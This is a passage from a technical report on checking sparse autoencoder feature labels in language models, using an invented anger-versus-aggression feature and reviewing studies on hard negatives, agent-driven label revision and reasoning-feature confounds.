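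An intruder that contained aggression without anger could reveal more, because an evaluator could pick it out only by noticing that the other four passages share anger. In the invented corpus, random sampling would choose such an intruder about once in 490 tests, and someone would still have to compare the evaluator's reasoning with the label.

Paulo and Belrose tried a variation in which all five passages activate the feature but one comes from a different part of the activation range. When four came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. With the roles reversed, it did so only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. The first arrangement might expose a feature that mixes anger and aggression, since its strongest examples contain both and its weaker ones may contain only one. But a clean anger feature could give the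 same result if its strongest examples describe rage and its weakest describe mild annoyance.

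## Can examples that separate the two concepts expose a wrong label?

Yes, a few well-chosen examples are enough. The invented corpus has 40 passages that contain anger or aggression but not both. The label "aggression" gives the wrong prediction about the anger feature on all 40, even though it scores 0.95 on the usual test, while the label "anger" gives the right one each time. Such passages are hard to obtain, because only one passage in 250 separates the two concepts, and a language model asked to write them may confuse the concepts too.

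### The two-by-two test

The test needs four groups of texts: some with both anger and aggression, some with only anger, some with only aggression, and some with neither. A researcher runs them all through the model and the SAE and records how strongly the feature responds. One invented set might look like this:

| | Aggressive | Not aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | Furious about the rent, Mara threw the landlord down the steps. | Furious about the rent, Mara walked the landlord down the steps. |
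| Not angry | Relaxed about the rent, Mara threw the landlord down the steps. | Relaxed about the rent, Mara walked the landlord down the steps. |

The four sentences have the same topic and length, and none contains swearing. If the aggressive texts came from crime reports and the angry ones from diaries, a feature for police vocabulary would look like an aggression feature. Even a difference in the number of marked words can reveal the answer, as Chen found for fuzzing.

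One set isn't enough, because a feature for the word "threw" would pass as an aggression feature here. A test needs many sets with different wording, and some should have swearing in all four texts. The next table shows how several kinds of feature would respond. The last two columns count each label's correct predictions on the 40 separating passages.

| The feature responds to | Both | Anger only | Aggression only | Neither | "Anger" | "Aggression" |
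|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive | 40 | 0 |
| Aggression | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive | 0 | 40 |
| Either concept | Active | Active | Active | Inactive | 20 | 20 |
| Only the two together | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | 20 | 20 |
| Swearing, found in half of each group | Half | Half | Half | Half | 20 | 20 |

The texts with both concepts or neither can't favour one label over the other, but without them the last three features would be harder to tell apart, and a feature that never responded to anything would score 20 for each label.

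The test needs fewer than forty separating texts. Suppose each text has a 15% chance of giving a misleading result, because the feature is noisy or the text is ambiguous. With ten texts, the right label would still beat the wrong one about 99% of the time.

Counting a feature as active whenever its activation exceeds zero can be too crude, though. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do research with SAEs, measured how the features that agents selected respond to hard negatives. The features that the model Kimi selected were active on 99% of the texts about the intended concept, but also on 55% of the hard negatives. Still, a text about the concept activated the feature more strongly than a hard negative in about 96% of pairs. The benchmark's expert-selected features were active on 61% of the hard negatives, but the text about the concept produced the stronger activation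 in 99% of pairs.

A two-by-two test should therefore compare activation strengths as well as count the texts that activate the feature. If an anger feature responds weakly to calm aggression, "anger" may be a good label for its strong activations. But a monitor that raises an alarm at any activation above zero would still flag both anger and calm aggression.

### Features that match neither label

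Average activations show how much of each concept a feature contains. Let $m_{11}$ be the feature's average activation on texts with both concepts, $m_{10}$ on texts with only anger, $m_{01}$ on texts with only aggression, and $m_{00}$ on texts with neither. The effect of adding anger to a text, averaged over aggressive and non-aggressive texts, is

$$E_{\text{anger}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{10} - m_{00}) + (m_{11} - m_{01})\big],$$

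and the effect of adding aggression is

$$E_{\text{aggression}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{01} - m_{00}) + (m_{11} - m_{10})\big].$$

A clean anger feature that activates at 1 on every angry text has an effect of 1 for anger and 0 for aggression. In the two-concept calculation, training produced a mixed feature whose direction is halfway between anger and aggression. Its activation is 1.41 on texts with both concepts, 0.71 on texts with only one, and 0 on texts with neither, so both of its effects are 0.71. In the version of the corpus with more angry than aggressive passages, the effects would be 0.80 for anger and 0.61 for aggression, which are also the cosines of the feature's direction with the two concepts.

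The halfway feature responds to all 40 separating passages, but "anger" and "aggression" each predict only 20 of those responses, so neither label passes. The label "anger or aggression" would correctly predict all 40. Explainers rarely write such labels, partly because instructions like the one in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline discourage lists of interpretations.

Most real SAEs also have thresholds, which can hide a mixture. With a threshold of 0.8, the halfway feature's activation falls from 1.41 to 0.61 on texts with both concepts and from 0.71 to zero on texts with only one. "Angry aggression" would then accurately label the feature's responses, although its decoder direction would still add equal amounts of the two concepts to the rebuilt activation.

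### Finding separating texts

Many pipelines still don't look for hard negatives. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how labelling pipeline design affects scores, grades each label with ten random sentences on which the feature is inactive. In the invented corpus, ten random inactive passages have only a 2% chance of including any calm aggression.

To find better counterexamples, EleutherAI used other SAE features whose decoder directions are similar to the tested feature's, an idea that came from feature splitting. EleutherAI left the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that are active together. For example, the feature most similar to the anger feature might really track aggression, but if 90% of the passages that activate it also contain anger, those passages would be useless as counterexamples. A researcher can avoid this by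 using only passages on which the tested feature is inactive.

In the invented corpus, this requirement leaves only the 20 passages with calm aggression. If these are the only negatives, the label "aggression" fits 180 of the 200 activating examples and wrongly fits all 20 negatives. Its balanced accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.45, while "anger" still scores 1.0. But the method only works if the dictionary has a separate aggression feature. Small dictionaries are the most likely to lack one, and mixing is also worst in them.

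Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead searched for close negatives by sentence similarity, which doesn't depend on which features the SAE has learned. They found that existing labels tend to be too broad and that their harder negatives exposed biases in earlier methods. Labels also improved when the explainer wrote them in separate components and refined them through a branching series of revisions. For an anger feature, sentences that resemble "Livid, she hurled the bottle" but don't activate the feature could describe calm violence. They could also be harmless sentences about bottles, so similarity alone doesn't guarantee a text that separates anger from violence.

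An image study suggests that close negatives are less useful for writing labels. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) gave an explainer images that activate a feature, along with different kinds of negatives, and measured how well the resulting label predicted the feature's activity on other images. The table shows the F1 scores, in percent, with GPT-4.1 as the explainer.

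| Negatives given to the explainer | Synthetic faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Most similar real images | 58.6 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Generated images that differ in the concept | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Using the most similar real images as negatives did worse than using no negatives. Meissen and colleagues think this is because real images that differ only in the relevant concept are rare. Generated pairs helped with faces, where a concept such as glasses is easy to remove, but not with concepts like "open water" that take up the whole image. Even for faces, the gain disappeared when a Qwen model replaced GPT-4.1. These scores came from ordinary test images, where a label gets no credit for distinguishing very similar images, so they are weak evidence against using hard negatives to grade labels.

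### One label for many features

Two features with the same label are a good place to look for errors. McCann calls this situation descriptive collision. In the collection of 722 features with human labels, McCann found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. The loss of information can be measured in bits:

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$. If every feature had its own label, the labels would carry $\log_2 722$, or 9.50 bits, but they carried 6.65. The 2.85-bit difference means that reading a label effectively narrows the choice to about seven features.

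Detection scores can't reveal this ambiguity, so McCann proposes two remedies. The simpler one divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it, so the score for "plural nouns" would fall by a factor of 101. This penalty seems too harsh, because more than half of the repeated labels occur in several layers, where different features may well respond to the same thing. It also wouldn't lower the score of a wrong label that only one feature has.

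His other remedy, discrimination scoring, comes very close to the two-by-two test:

1. For the tested feature, find other features that are active on many of the same texts.
2. For each of these, choose one text that activates only the tested feature and one that activates only the other feature.
3. Give a language model the tested feature's label and both texts, and have it estimate for each how likely the feature is to be active.
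4. Count how often the text that really activates the tested feature gets the higher estimate.

Suppose a dictionary has a clean anger feature and a clean aggression feature, both labelled "aggression". For the anger feature, the two texts would show harmless anger and calm aggression. A good judge would choose the calm aggression text every time, so the wrong label would score 0. The same label would score 1 on the aggression feature. A vague label such as "emotional conflict" would probably score near 0.5 on both.

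McCann proposed this method but did not run it. He estimates that with eight similar features and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. The method defines its groups by features, whereas the two-by-two test defines them by concepts. If the dictionary has a mixed feature instead of a clean aggression feature, the groups will mix concepts too.

### Writing separating texts

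Writing new texts avoids the search for existing examples. In the simplest method, called generation scoring, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the score is the share that activates the feature. EleutherAI tried this with ten texts for each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the texts activated the feature. Either the labels left out necessary context or the model was bad at writing the texts.

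Generation scoring estimates a label's precision, but only for the kinds of text the model writes. If nine in ten of its aggressive texts also contain anger, as in the corpus, an anger feature labelled "aggression" will respond to nine in ten and the label will look good. The model therefore has to be told to write aggression without anger. In 2024, EleutherAI warned that models weren't good at writing negations or texts that almost contain a concept. Current models are presumably much better at this, and Ma, Liang and colleagues have used one to construct counterexamples for "reasoning" features.

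Another approach is to divide a concept into parts and test each one separately. The forum post *exploring decomposability of sae features* did this for concepts such as "physicist", using 15 generated phrases per feature, three for each of five parts. One phrase described someone doing experiments on optics and gravity without using the word "physicist". About 35% of the features responded to all the parts. The labels of the others might be too broad, but three phrases per part is a small sample, and a part of a concept isn't always an example of it. A feature for physicists need not respond to every laboratory, even though a laboratory is part of what "physicist" suggests. Threats, insults and blows would be better test cases for a feature labelled "aggression", because each is an example of aggression.

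Changing a few words in an existing text gives the closest match. EleutherAI suggested replacing the active words with synonyms that don't activate the feature, to check whether a label for a group of words is precise enough. Another suggestion was to replace the surrounding context, to check whether a label depends too much on it. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), an older study of sentiment classifiers, replaced a positive word in a sentence with one that had the opposite effect on the same internal feature, which reversed the classifier's prediction 73.1% of the time. Single-word edits can therefore reveal what a model depends on, but the researchers chose the words by their effect on the feature, so the edits couldn't test whether a separately written label was right.

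Whoever writes a two-by-two test has to choose words by their meaning before checking how the feature responds. Even then, changing one word may change more than the intended concept. For example, "threw" makes the sentence about Mara aggressive, but it may also make a reader doubt that she was relaxed about the rent.

A text generator can introduce this kind of doubt systematically. Suppose it always depicts aggression as angry, so all 20 texts meant to show calm aggression contain anger. An anger feature would then be active on all 40 separating texts, exactly like a feature that responds to either concept. If only a quarter of the aggression-only texts contained anger, the label "anger" would still correctly predict the feature's activity on 35 texts, compared with 5 for "aggression".

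As a safeguard, a different model or a person can answer two questions about every text without knowing its group: is anyone angry, and does anyone act or speak to cause harm? Texts whose answers don't match their group can be dropped. Datasets that people have already annotated for both concepts would be even better. Model ratings are least reliable for borderline texts, where they matter most. Puri and colleagues compared the ratings of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The two agreed on 93.4% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as free of a concept and 79.3% of those it rated as containing a clear example, but on only 44.8% of those where it rated the concept as partly present.

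### What FADE's four measures would show

FADE, the method that Puri and colleagues used on the "belt" label, calculates clarity from the feature's activations on texts written from the label and on random texts:

$$G = \big|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation on a text with the concept and $a_n$ is the activation on a text without it. The score is 1 if the texts with the concept always activate the feature more, and 0 if there is no difference. Responsiveness applies the same formula to real texts that a language model has rated for the concept. Purity is the average precision on the same rated texts, ranked from strongest to weakest activation. This is the sum of the precision at each step down the ranking, weighted by the increase in recall.

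Faithfulness measures how much control a feature has over whether its labelled concept appears in the model's output. Puri and colleagues strengthen or weaken the feature while the model generates text, then use a language model to rate how often the concept appears. If it appears in 10% of outputs with the feature set to zero and in 40% at the most effective setting, faithfulness is (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.33.

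The last two columns below compare the label "aggression" on the anger feature with real labels from Neuronpedia for an SAE with about 16,000 features. The invented figures are based on the assumptions that every response has the same strength, ties count as half, and nine in ten generated aggressive texts contain anger.

| Measure | What a low score suggests | "Aggression" on the anger feature | Average real label |
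|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The label is wrong, or too vague to produce texts that activate the feature | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Responsiveness | Real texts that fit the label activate the feature no more than others | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Purity | The feature also responds strongly to other things | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness | Changing the feature doesn't bring the concept into the output | Probably well above zero | 0.17 |

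The wrong label does much better than the average real label on the first three measures, mainly because many real features are messy and the anger feature is clean. FADE would therefore be good at finding vague labels and features with several unrelated meanings, but this error would not stand out.

The method could even hide the wrong label, because Puri and colleagues discard real texts where the rater finds the concept only partly present. A rater might well decide that passages about harmless fury partly show "aggression". Discarding those 20 passages would raise the wrong label's purity from 0.81 to 0.90. Changing the generated texts has a much larger effect. If the generator wrote only about calm aggressors, clarity would fall from 0.88 to 0.02.

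Puri and colleagues' results support using several measures. For neurons in a Llama model, the 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than the full set on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. Puri and colleagues also found many SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Their labels were close to the right concept but not precise enough to produce activating texts. This problem was worse in larger dictionaries. The average clarity of Neuronpedia's labels was 0.43 with 16,000 features and 0.29 with about 65,000.

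### When the feature is at fault

If a feature stays inactive on texts that fit its label, the label may be too broad, or the feature may miss texts of the kind it normally responds to. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) separate these possibilities by testing the feature without using its label. They give 15 texts that activate the feature to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

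Sensitivity is roughly the precision that a perfect label would have. To see how it relates to the precision of an actual label, let $s$ be the share of texts fitting the label that also resemble the feature's examples, $S$ the feature's sensitivity, and $r$ its response rate on the other texts that fit the label. Then

$$\text{precision} = s\,S + (1 - s)\,r.$$

For the label "aggression" on the anger feature, $s$ is 0.9 because nine in ten aggressive passages are angry. With $S$ at 1 and $r$ at 0, the precision is 0.9, which falls short of 1 because the label is wrong. If the feature missed half of angry texts, the precision would fall to 0.45, and even the correct label, "anger", would have a precision of only 0.5.

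Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features from an SAE with 1 million features. Of the 1,347 with the best automatic interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the newly generated texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. About 6% of these high-scoring features thus had serious gaps that the automatic scores did not detect. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable in kind from its real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. The low response rates therefore seem to reflect the features and not badly written texts.

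Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million. Features in the larger SAEs miss more cases, even though a larger dictionary should mix concepts less. Absorption would produce this pattern, but the study didn't isolate the cause. The averages may be too high because they cover only fairly common features that also respond to short excerpts, a restriction that excluded 79% of the sampled features in the largest SAEs.

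A feature that tracks anger could have perfect sensitivity whether its label is "anger" or "aggression", because the new texts would resemble its examples and contain anger. Tian and colleagues suggest using their generated texts to explore the boundary between active and inactive inputs. For this feature, that would mean removing the anger from some texts and the aggression from others.

In preliminary tests, they also found that adding an automatic label to the examples made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general or imprecise. Comparing texts generated with and without the label could itself be a useful test of labels.

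### The same meaning in another form

The two-by-two test changes the meaning of a text while keeping its form as constant as possible. Karne did the reverse with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and fixed rules convert one into the other, so a sentence can change script without changing its words or meaning.

Many features passed this test to some extent. The sets of features active on the same content in different forms had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.39, against 0.13 for a random baseline. But individual features often missed a sentence they should have responded to. The table shows how often this happened among content-labelled features that had already responded to the same content in English and Russian.

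| Layer | English, reworded | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Rewording the Serbian sentences changed the miss rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so wording wasn't the main cause of the misses. One feature labelled "political leaders" responded to a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries in every form except Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suggests that features work best on forms of text that are common in training data. A more general feature may respond when the specific one fails, but he didn't check this.

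These misses mean that the label's precision depends on the texts used to test it, not that "political leaders" names the wrong concept. A feature could pass the two-by-two test for aggression in English and still miss a third of the threats in another script. Testing the same sets of four texts in several languages would reveal such misses, and the comparison within each language would still show which concept the feature tracks.

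### Safety-related labels

Karne mentions "deception" and "violent content" as labels that could fail in this way, but he didn't test either. The closest published tests of safety-related concepts measure how well SAE features work as detectors. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages absent from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes trained on the model's activations, and partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

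Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments don't test whether SAE features represent concepts cleanly, because even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. This seems right about labels. Harmful intent may involve many features, each with an accurate label, and a classifier built from a few of them could still fail on a new kind of message. The result matters more for building a monitor than for checking labels.

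*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that Gemma 2 features for "answerability", a model's ability to recognise whether a question has an answer, transferred inconsistently to new datasets. Probes did better than the features on familiar kinds of data. A feature that works on one dataset but not another may be tracking something specific to the first, such as the phrasing of its unanswerable questions. A failure to transfer is therefore a reason to suspect the label, but it doesn't identify the concept the feature tracks.

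A two-by-two test for deception could vary whether the speaker intends to deceive and whether the statement is false. It would include honest mistakes, which are false but not deceptive, and true statements chosen to mislead. No published study seems to have run such a test for aggression and anger. The nearest design is McCann's discrimination scoring, which would compare aggression with anger only if the autoencoder's dictionary happened to have a feature for each.

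## Can a language model find the counterexamples itself?

A language model can usually find counterexamples within a few attempts if it can write texts and measure how the feature responds to them. It is less reliable at interpreting the results. In published tests, models have counted doubtful texts as counterexamples and misread activations they had just measured.

The fullest published case concerns features for reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested up to 100 candidate features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer, text collection and method of choosing candidates. None of the features they examined fully met their standard. This is the final version of the paper that contains the theorem about recurring cues.

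### What a reasoning feature would have to do

Ma and colleagues call a feature genuine only if it meets three conditions:

- Reasoning specificity: it responds reliably to text that involves reasoning, and much less to other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it doesn't respond to text that merely contains phrases common in written reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Semantic invariance: its response stays about the same when someone rewrites the text in other words and keeps the logic.

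An "aggression" feature that met the same conditions would activate on aggressive passages but not on swearing between friends, and it would still activate on a threat after someone reworded it.

To find candidates, the researchers compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages of general text, each cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning came either from difficult maths problems or from a collection of general questions. For each feature they took the highest activation in every passage and calculated Cohen's d:

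$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average activations, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. If a feature averages 5 on reasoning and 3 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2, then $d$ is 1. The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest $d$. In the 14 main configurations, the average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they clearly responded more to the reasoning passages. Several earlier studies had identified "reasoning features" in a similar way.

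One result suggests that many candidates track the style of a particular collection. For six layers of two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen with the maths problems were also among the 100 chosen with the general questions, whereas a feature for reasoning in general should be in both sets.

### Inserting a few words

The researchers then tested whether a few words were enough to activate the candidates, a method they call token injection. They found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted them into ordinary text in eight different ways. In the simplest, they put three of these tokens at the start of a 64-token passage. In others, they scattered the tokens, replaced random words with them, or inserted phrases of two or three tokens. For each version, they compared 500 passages with the insertion to 500 without. They then classified each feature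 by its largest $d$ across the eight versions.

| Class | Largest $d$ | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

The shares are averages over the 14 main configurations. Across these configurations, inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of candidates, which is the paper's headline figure and includes the weak effects. Across the other eight configurations, the range was 43% to 96%.

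The threshold for a weak effect, a $d$ of 0.2, is low. If activations followed a normal distribution, a passage with inserted words would activate the feature more than an ordinary passage 56% of the time at that threshold, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A $d$ of 0.8 would give 71%. With 500 passages in each group, fewer than 1% of features would reach 0.2 by chance, even with eight tries, but many of these effects are small. Counting only the large ones, the range in the main configurations falls to 23% to 66%. In two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it is 1% to 8%.

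In the configuration with the fewest token-driven features of any kind among the main 14, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text and 558 on real reasoning, only about a third higher. The most effective insertion of words into ordinary text raised the mean to 550, closing 94% of that gap. The median was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after the insertion and 144 on real reasoning, so by that measure the inserted words closed just over a third of the gap.

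Token injection needs more care with a label like "aggression". Adding "wait" to a weather report doesn't turn it into reasoning, but adding "stabbed" may well make it aggressive. A correct aggression feature would then fire on the edited report and look as if it were only detecting the word. The inserted words should be common in aggressive text but not make a text aggressive by themselves, like swear words and "furious".

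### Letting Gemini write the counterexamples

For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues used Google's model Gemini 3 Pro in a loop:

1. Gemini gets the feature's most active tokens and several reasoning passages that activate it strongly, with the activation on each token. It proposes a hypothesis about the pattern that the feature detects.
2. It writes five texts that contain this pattern but no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if its highest activation is more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning passages.
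3. It rewrites strongly activating reasoning passages in five new versions that keep the reasoning and change the wording. A version counts as a false negative if its activation stays below a twentieth of the same maximum.
4. The program repeats the writing steps until it has three false positives and three false negatives, or until ten rounds have passed.
5. Gemini reviews all the evidence and decides whether the feature is genuine or a confound, meaning that it tracks something that merely accompanies reasoning.

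The researchers tested up to 20 features per configuration this way, for a total of 248 in the main experiments. Gemini classified none of them as genuine, and it classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Another 126 tests in the other eight configurations had the same outcome.

In a typical case, Gemini described a feature in Gemma-3-4B as a detector for the phrase "First, I need to". One false positive was someone saying they first need to wipe a table because it is covered in crumbs. For a false negative, Gemini rewrote the solution to a problem about a girl with seven marbles who finds two more. The new version still added 7 and 2 to get 9, but began with an instruction to note the seven marbles. The feature responded as strongly to the remark about the table as to real problem-solving, and hardly at all to the rewritten solution. This is convincing evidence against the label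 "reasoning".

Gemini's own description can't be quite right, though. The feature is active on "I", and Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activation there can't depend on "need to", which comes afterwards. The feature can detect at most "First, I" and whatever came before it. Finding counterexamples to one label doesn't guarantee that the next label is correct.

Some of the counterexamples are also doubtful. For another feature, Gemini offered a text about assembling a bookshelf as an example without reasoning. The narrator has to determine which board goes at the bottom and decides to look for the pre-drilled holes, which many people would call reasoning. Some false negatives are doubtful too. One feature responded to a passage that works through the ethical concerns of AI step by step, and the "paraphrase" was a single statement that the risks are greatest when companies collect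 data. A reasoning feature should stop responding when a rewrite removes the steps.

### How much "none of 248" proves

Ma and colleagues do not report testing the procedure on a feature known to be good, or having people check the counterexamples. A result of zero could therefore mean that none of the features track reasoning, or that the procedure rejects every feature.

The thresholds are strict for each text, but only a few texts have to fail. Suppose a good but imperfect feature makes each kind of error on 10% of the texts Gemini writes. Ten rounds produce 50 texts of each kind, so if the errors are independent, Gemini would find at least three false positives and three false negatives about 79% of the time. Such a feature would usually have enough counterexamples to look like a confound. Gemini could still accept it, because it weighs all the evidence in its final decision, but there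 is no stated success rate that a feature must reach.

However, most of the tested features failed much faster than this. Of the 153 for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 47 needed one, 68 needed two, and only three used all ten. A feature with 10% errors would have less than a 1% chance of failing within two rounds. Even if Gemini misjudged some texts, most of these features probably track wording or style.

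The paper states that its results don't rule out features that mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning. The results also don't rule out reasoning that the model spreads over many features or represents in a nonlinear way that no single feature would capture. The candidates came from dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 features, and a larger one might contain something better. The experiments do show that a large difference in average activation between two collections of text is poor evidence for a label, because the collections differ in many ways at once.

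A small steering experiment adds little to this. Amplifying one of three candidates in Gemma-3-12B lowered the model's score on a four-option science exam from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the amplification probably damaged the model's answers in general.

The procedure is practical for a shortlist but slow for a whole dictionary. It took about two hours per configuration on one graphics processor, or roughly six minutes per feature. At that pace, 16,384 features would take 68 days.

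### Agents that revise the label

Someone who uses a dictionary of features needs a better label as well as a reason to reject the old one. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system of language-model agents that tests labels and rewrites them. GPT-5 plays all the roles. As the explainer, it reads ten strongly activating passages and proposes four hypotheses, at least one of which has to concern what does not activate the feature. As the designer, it writes a test text for each hypothesis. The program measures the feature's activation, and GPT-5 then chooses one of four actions:

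- Accept the hypothesis if the text activates the feature strongly, as predicted.
- Reject it if repeated tests fail.
- Refine it if the prediction was partly right.
- Keep it for now but write a different test, if the result contradicts the prediction and the reason is unclear.

When every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, a reviewer checks for gaps and can request more tests. It then combines the accepted hypotheses into a final label.

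Neuronpedia labelled one feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions ending in "n't". The agents tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another label, for a feature in Gemma-2-2B, described locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. A sentence about a man turning the lock on a door didn't activate the feature, which confirmed that it wasn't responding to the word "lock" in general. An anger feature labelled "aggression" needs the same kind of test, one that separates the labelled concept from a closely related one.

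Han and colleagues compared their labels with ones that GPT-5 wrote in a single attempt, following Neuronpedia's method, and measured the generative and predictive accuracy of both. Generative accuracy is a stricter form of generation scoring in which a text must activate the feature at more than half of its maximum. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score. Their labels raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71, averaged over four layers in each of three models. The gains in generative accuracy for single layers ranged from 29% to 458%, but the largest started from a score of 0.12, and each layer's figures cover only ten features.

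Part of the difference between the two measures probably arises because the agents revise a label by writing texts and checking whether those texts activate the feature, which is almost exactly how generative accuracy is measured. Generative accuracy also doesn't account for recall, so a label that covered only a fraction of the feature's activity could still get a perfect score.

The rule for accepting a hypothesis is a greater problem for neighbouring concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the critical question to be whether a description separates the intended property from its alternatives, but a hypothesis here can pass on texts that fit the alternatives just as well. The reviewer's instructions call for two or three tests per hypothesis. If nine in ten of the aggressive texts that GPT-5 writes also contain anger, three in a row would activate an anger feature 73% of the time, and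 "aggression" would pass along with "anger". The system treats several accepted hypotheses as a sign that the feature has several meanings, so a feature that tracks only anger could get a label covering both concepts.

### Starting from the concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* reverses the task by starting from a concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms. An AI agent has to find the feature that best matches it among the 131,072 in one SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The agent can submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which features respond most, or measure features it already suspects. The benchmark has 20 concepts, and ten agents attempted each one three times. After an agent submits its choice, the evaluator tests that feature on texts the agent hasn't seen, including hard negatives.

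The agents were good at finding features that respond more to the concept than to the control texts. On a selectivity score where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, the best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.9, the weakest scored 83.4, and the features chosen by experts scored 98.9. The agents were much worse at finding features that bring the concept into the model's output. The highest agent score there was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts.

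Claude Opus 5 found useful counterexamples itself when searching for a "cat" feature. One candidate had an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. Opus then tried phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats, and the candidate reached 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter". Opus concluded that the candidate was detecting a string of letters, rejected it, and chose the same feature as the experts.

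The same model, Opus, failed on Portuguese, although its test was equally good. It wrote one sentence about going to a bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The candidate activated more strongly on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8), which should have ruled it out, but Opus submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. Its candidate activated at 70.3 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and GLM-5.2 called this negligible in its report.

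Both errors came after the agent had collected the evidence it needed. A fixed rule, such as requiring texts with the concept to activate the feature more than the controls do, would have caught the Portuguese error automatically. Writing more texts seems to help less than adding such a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 texts per concept and came seventh overall, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first.

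The benchmark's task could also test an existing label. An agent would search the dictionary twice, once for aggression without anger and once for anger without aggression. If the feature labelled "aggression" came up only in the second search, the label would be suspect. Someone would have to name anger as the rival concept in advance.

### A search on "aggression"

Suppose the loop runs on the imaginary feature from the start of this report, which is labelled "aggression" but tracks anger. Its strongest activation is 9.4, so by the thresholds in the reasoning study, a false positive needs an activation above 4.7 and a false negative needs one below 0.47. All the activations below are invented.

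In the first round, the model writes obvious examples of aggression, such as a bar fight, a shouted insult and a man kicking in a door. The feature activates at 8 or more on each, because everyone in these scenes is furious. If the search stopped here, it would confirm the wrong label.

In the second round, the model therefore has to list other concepts that fit the same examples, which might include anger, insulting words and physical force. It then writes texts for which the label and one of these concepts lead to different predictions.

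| Kind of text | Example | Aggression? | Rival tested | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite threat | "If you repeat that, I'm afraid I shall have to break your jaw," he said pleasantly. | Yes | Anger | 0.3 |
| Angry grief | At the graveside he shook with rage at the illness that had taken her. | No | Anger | 8.6 |
| Quoted insult | The dictionary lists "scum" as an insult and marks it as informal. | No | Insulting words | 0.2 |
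| Contact sport | The two forwards collided at full speed, got up laughing and shook hands. | No | Physical force | 0.4 |

The feature doesn't activate on the polite threat, a false negative for "aggression", but does activate on the angry grief, a false positive. It also stays inactive on the dictionary entry, which is evidence against insulting words as the explanation, and on the rugby collision, which is evidence against physical force.

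The polite threat is a rewrite of the feature's strongest example, "Say that again and I'll break your jaw," he roared. The rewrite removed the anger but also made the wording more formal, and either change could explain the drop in activation. The model should write another version that changes the wording but keeps the anger: "Beside himself, he bellowed that one more remark like that would cost the man his jaw." If this version activates the feature at 8.7, the formal wording probably didn't cause the drop.

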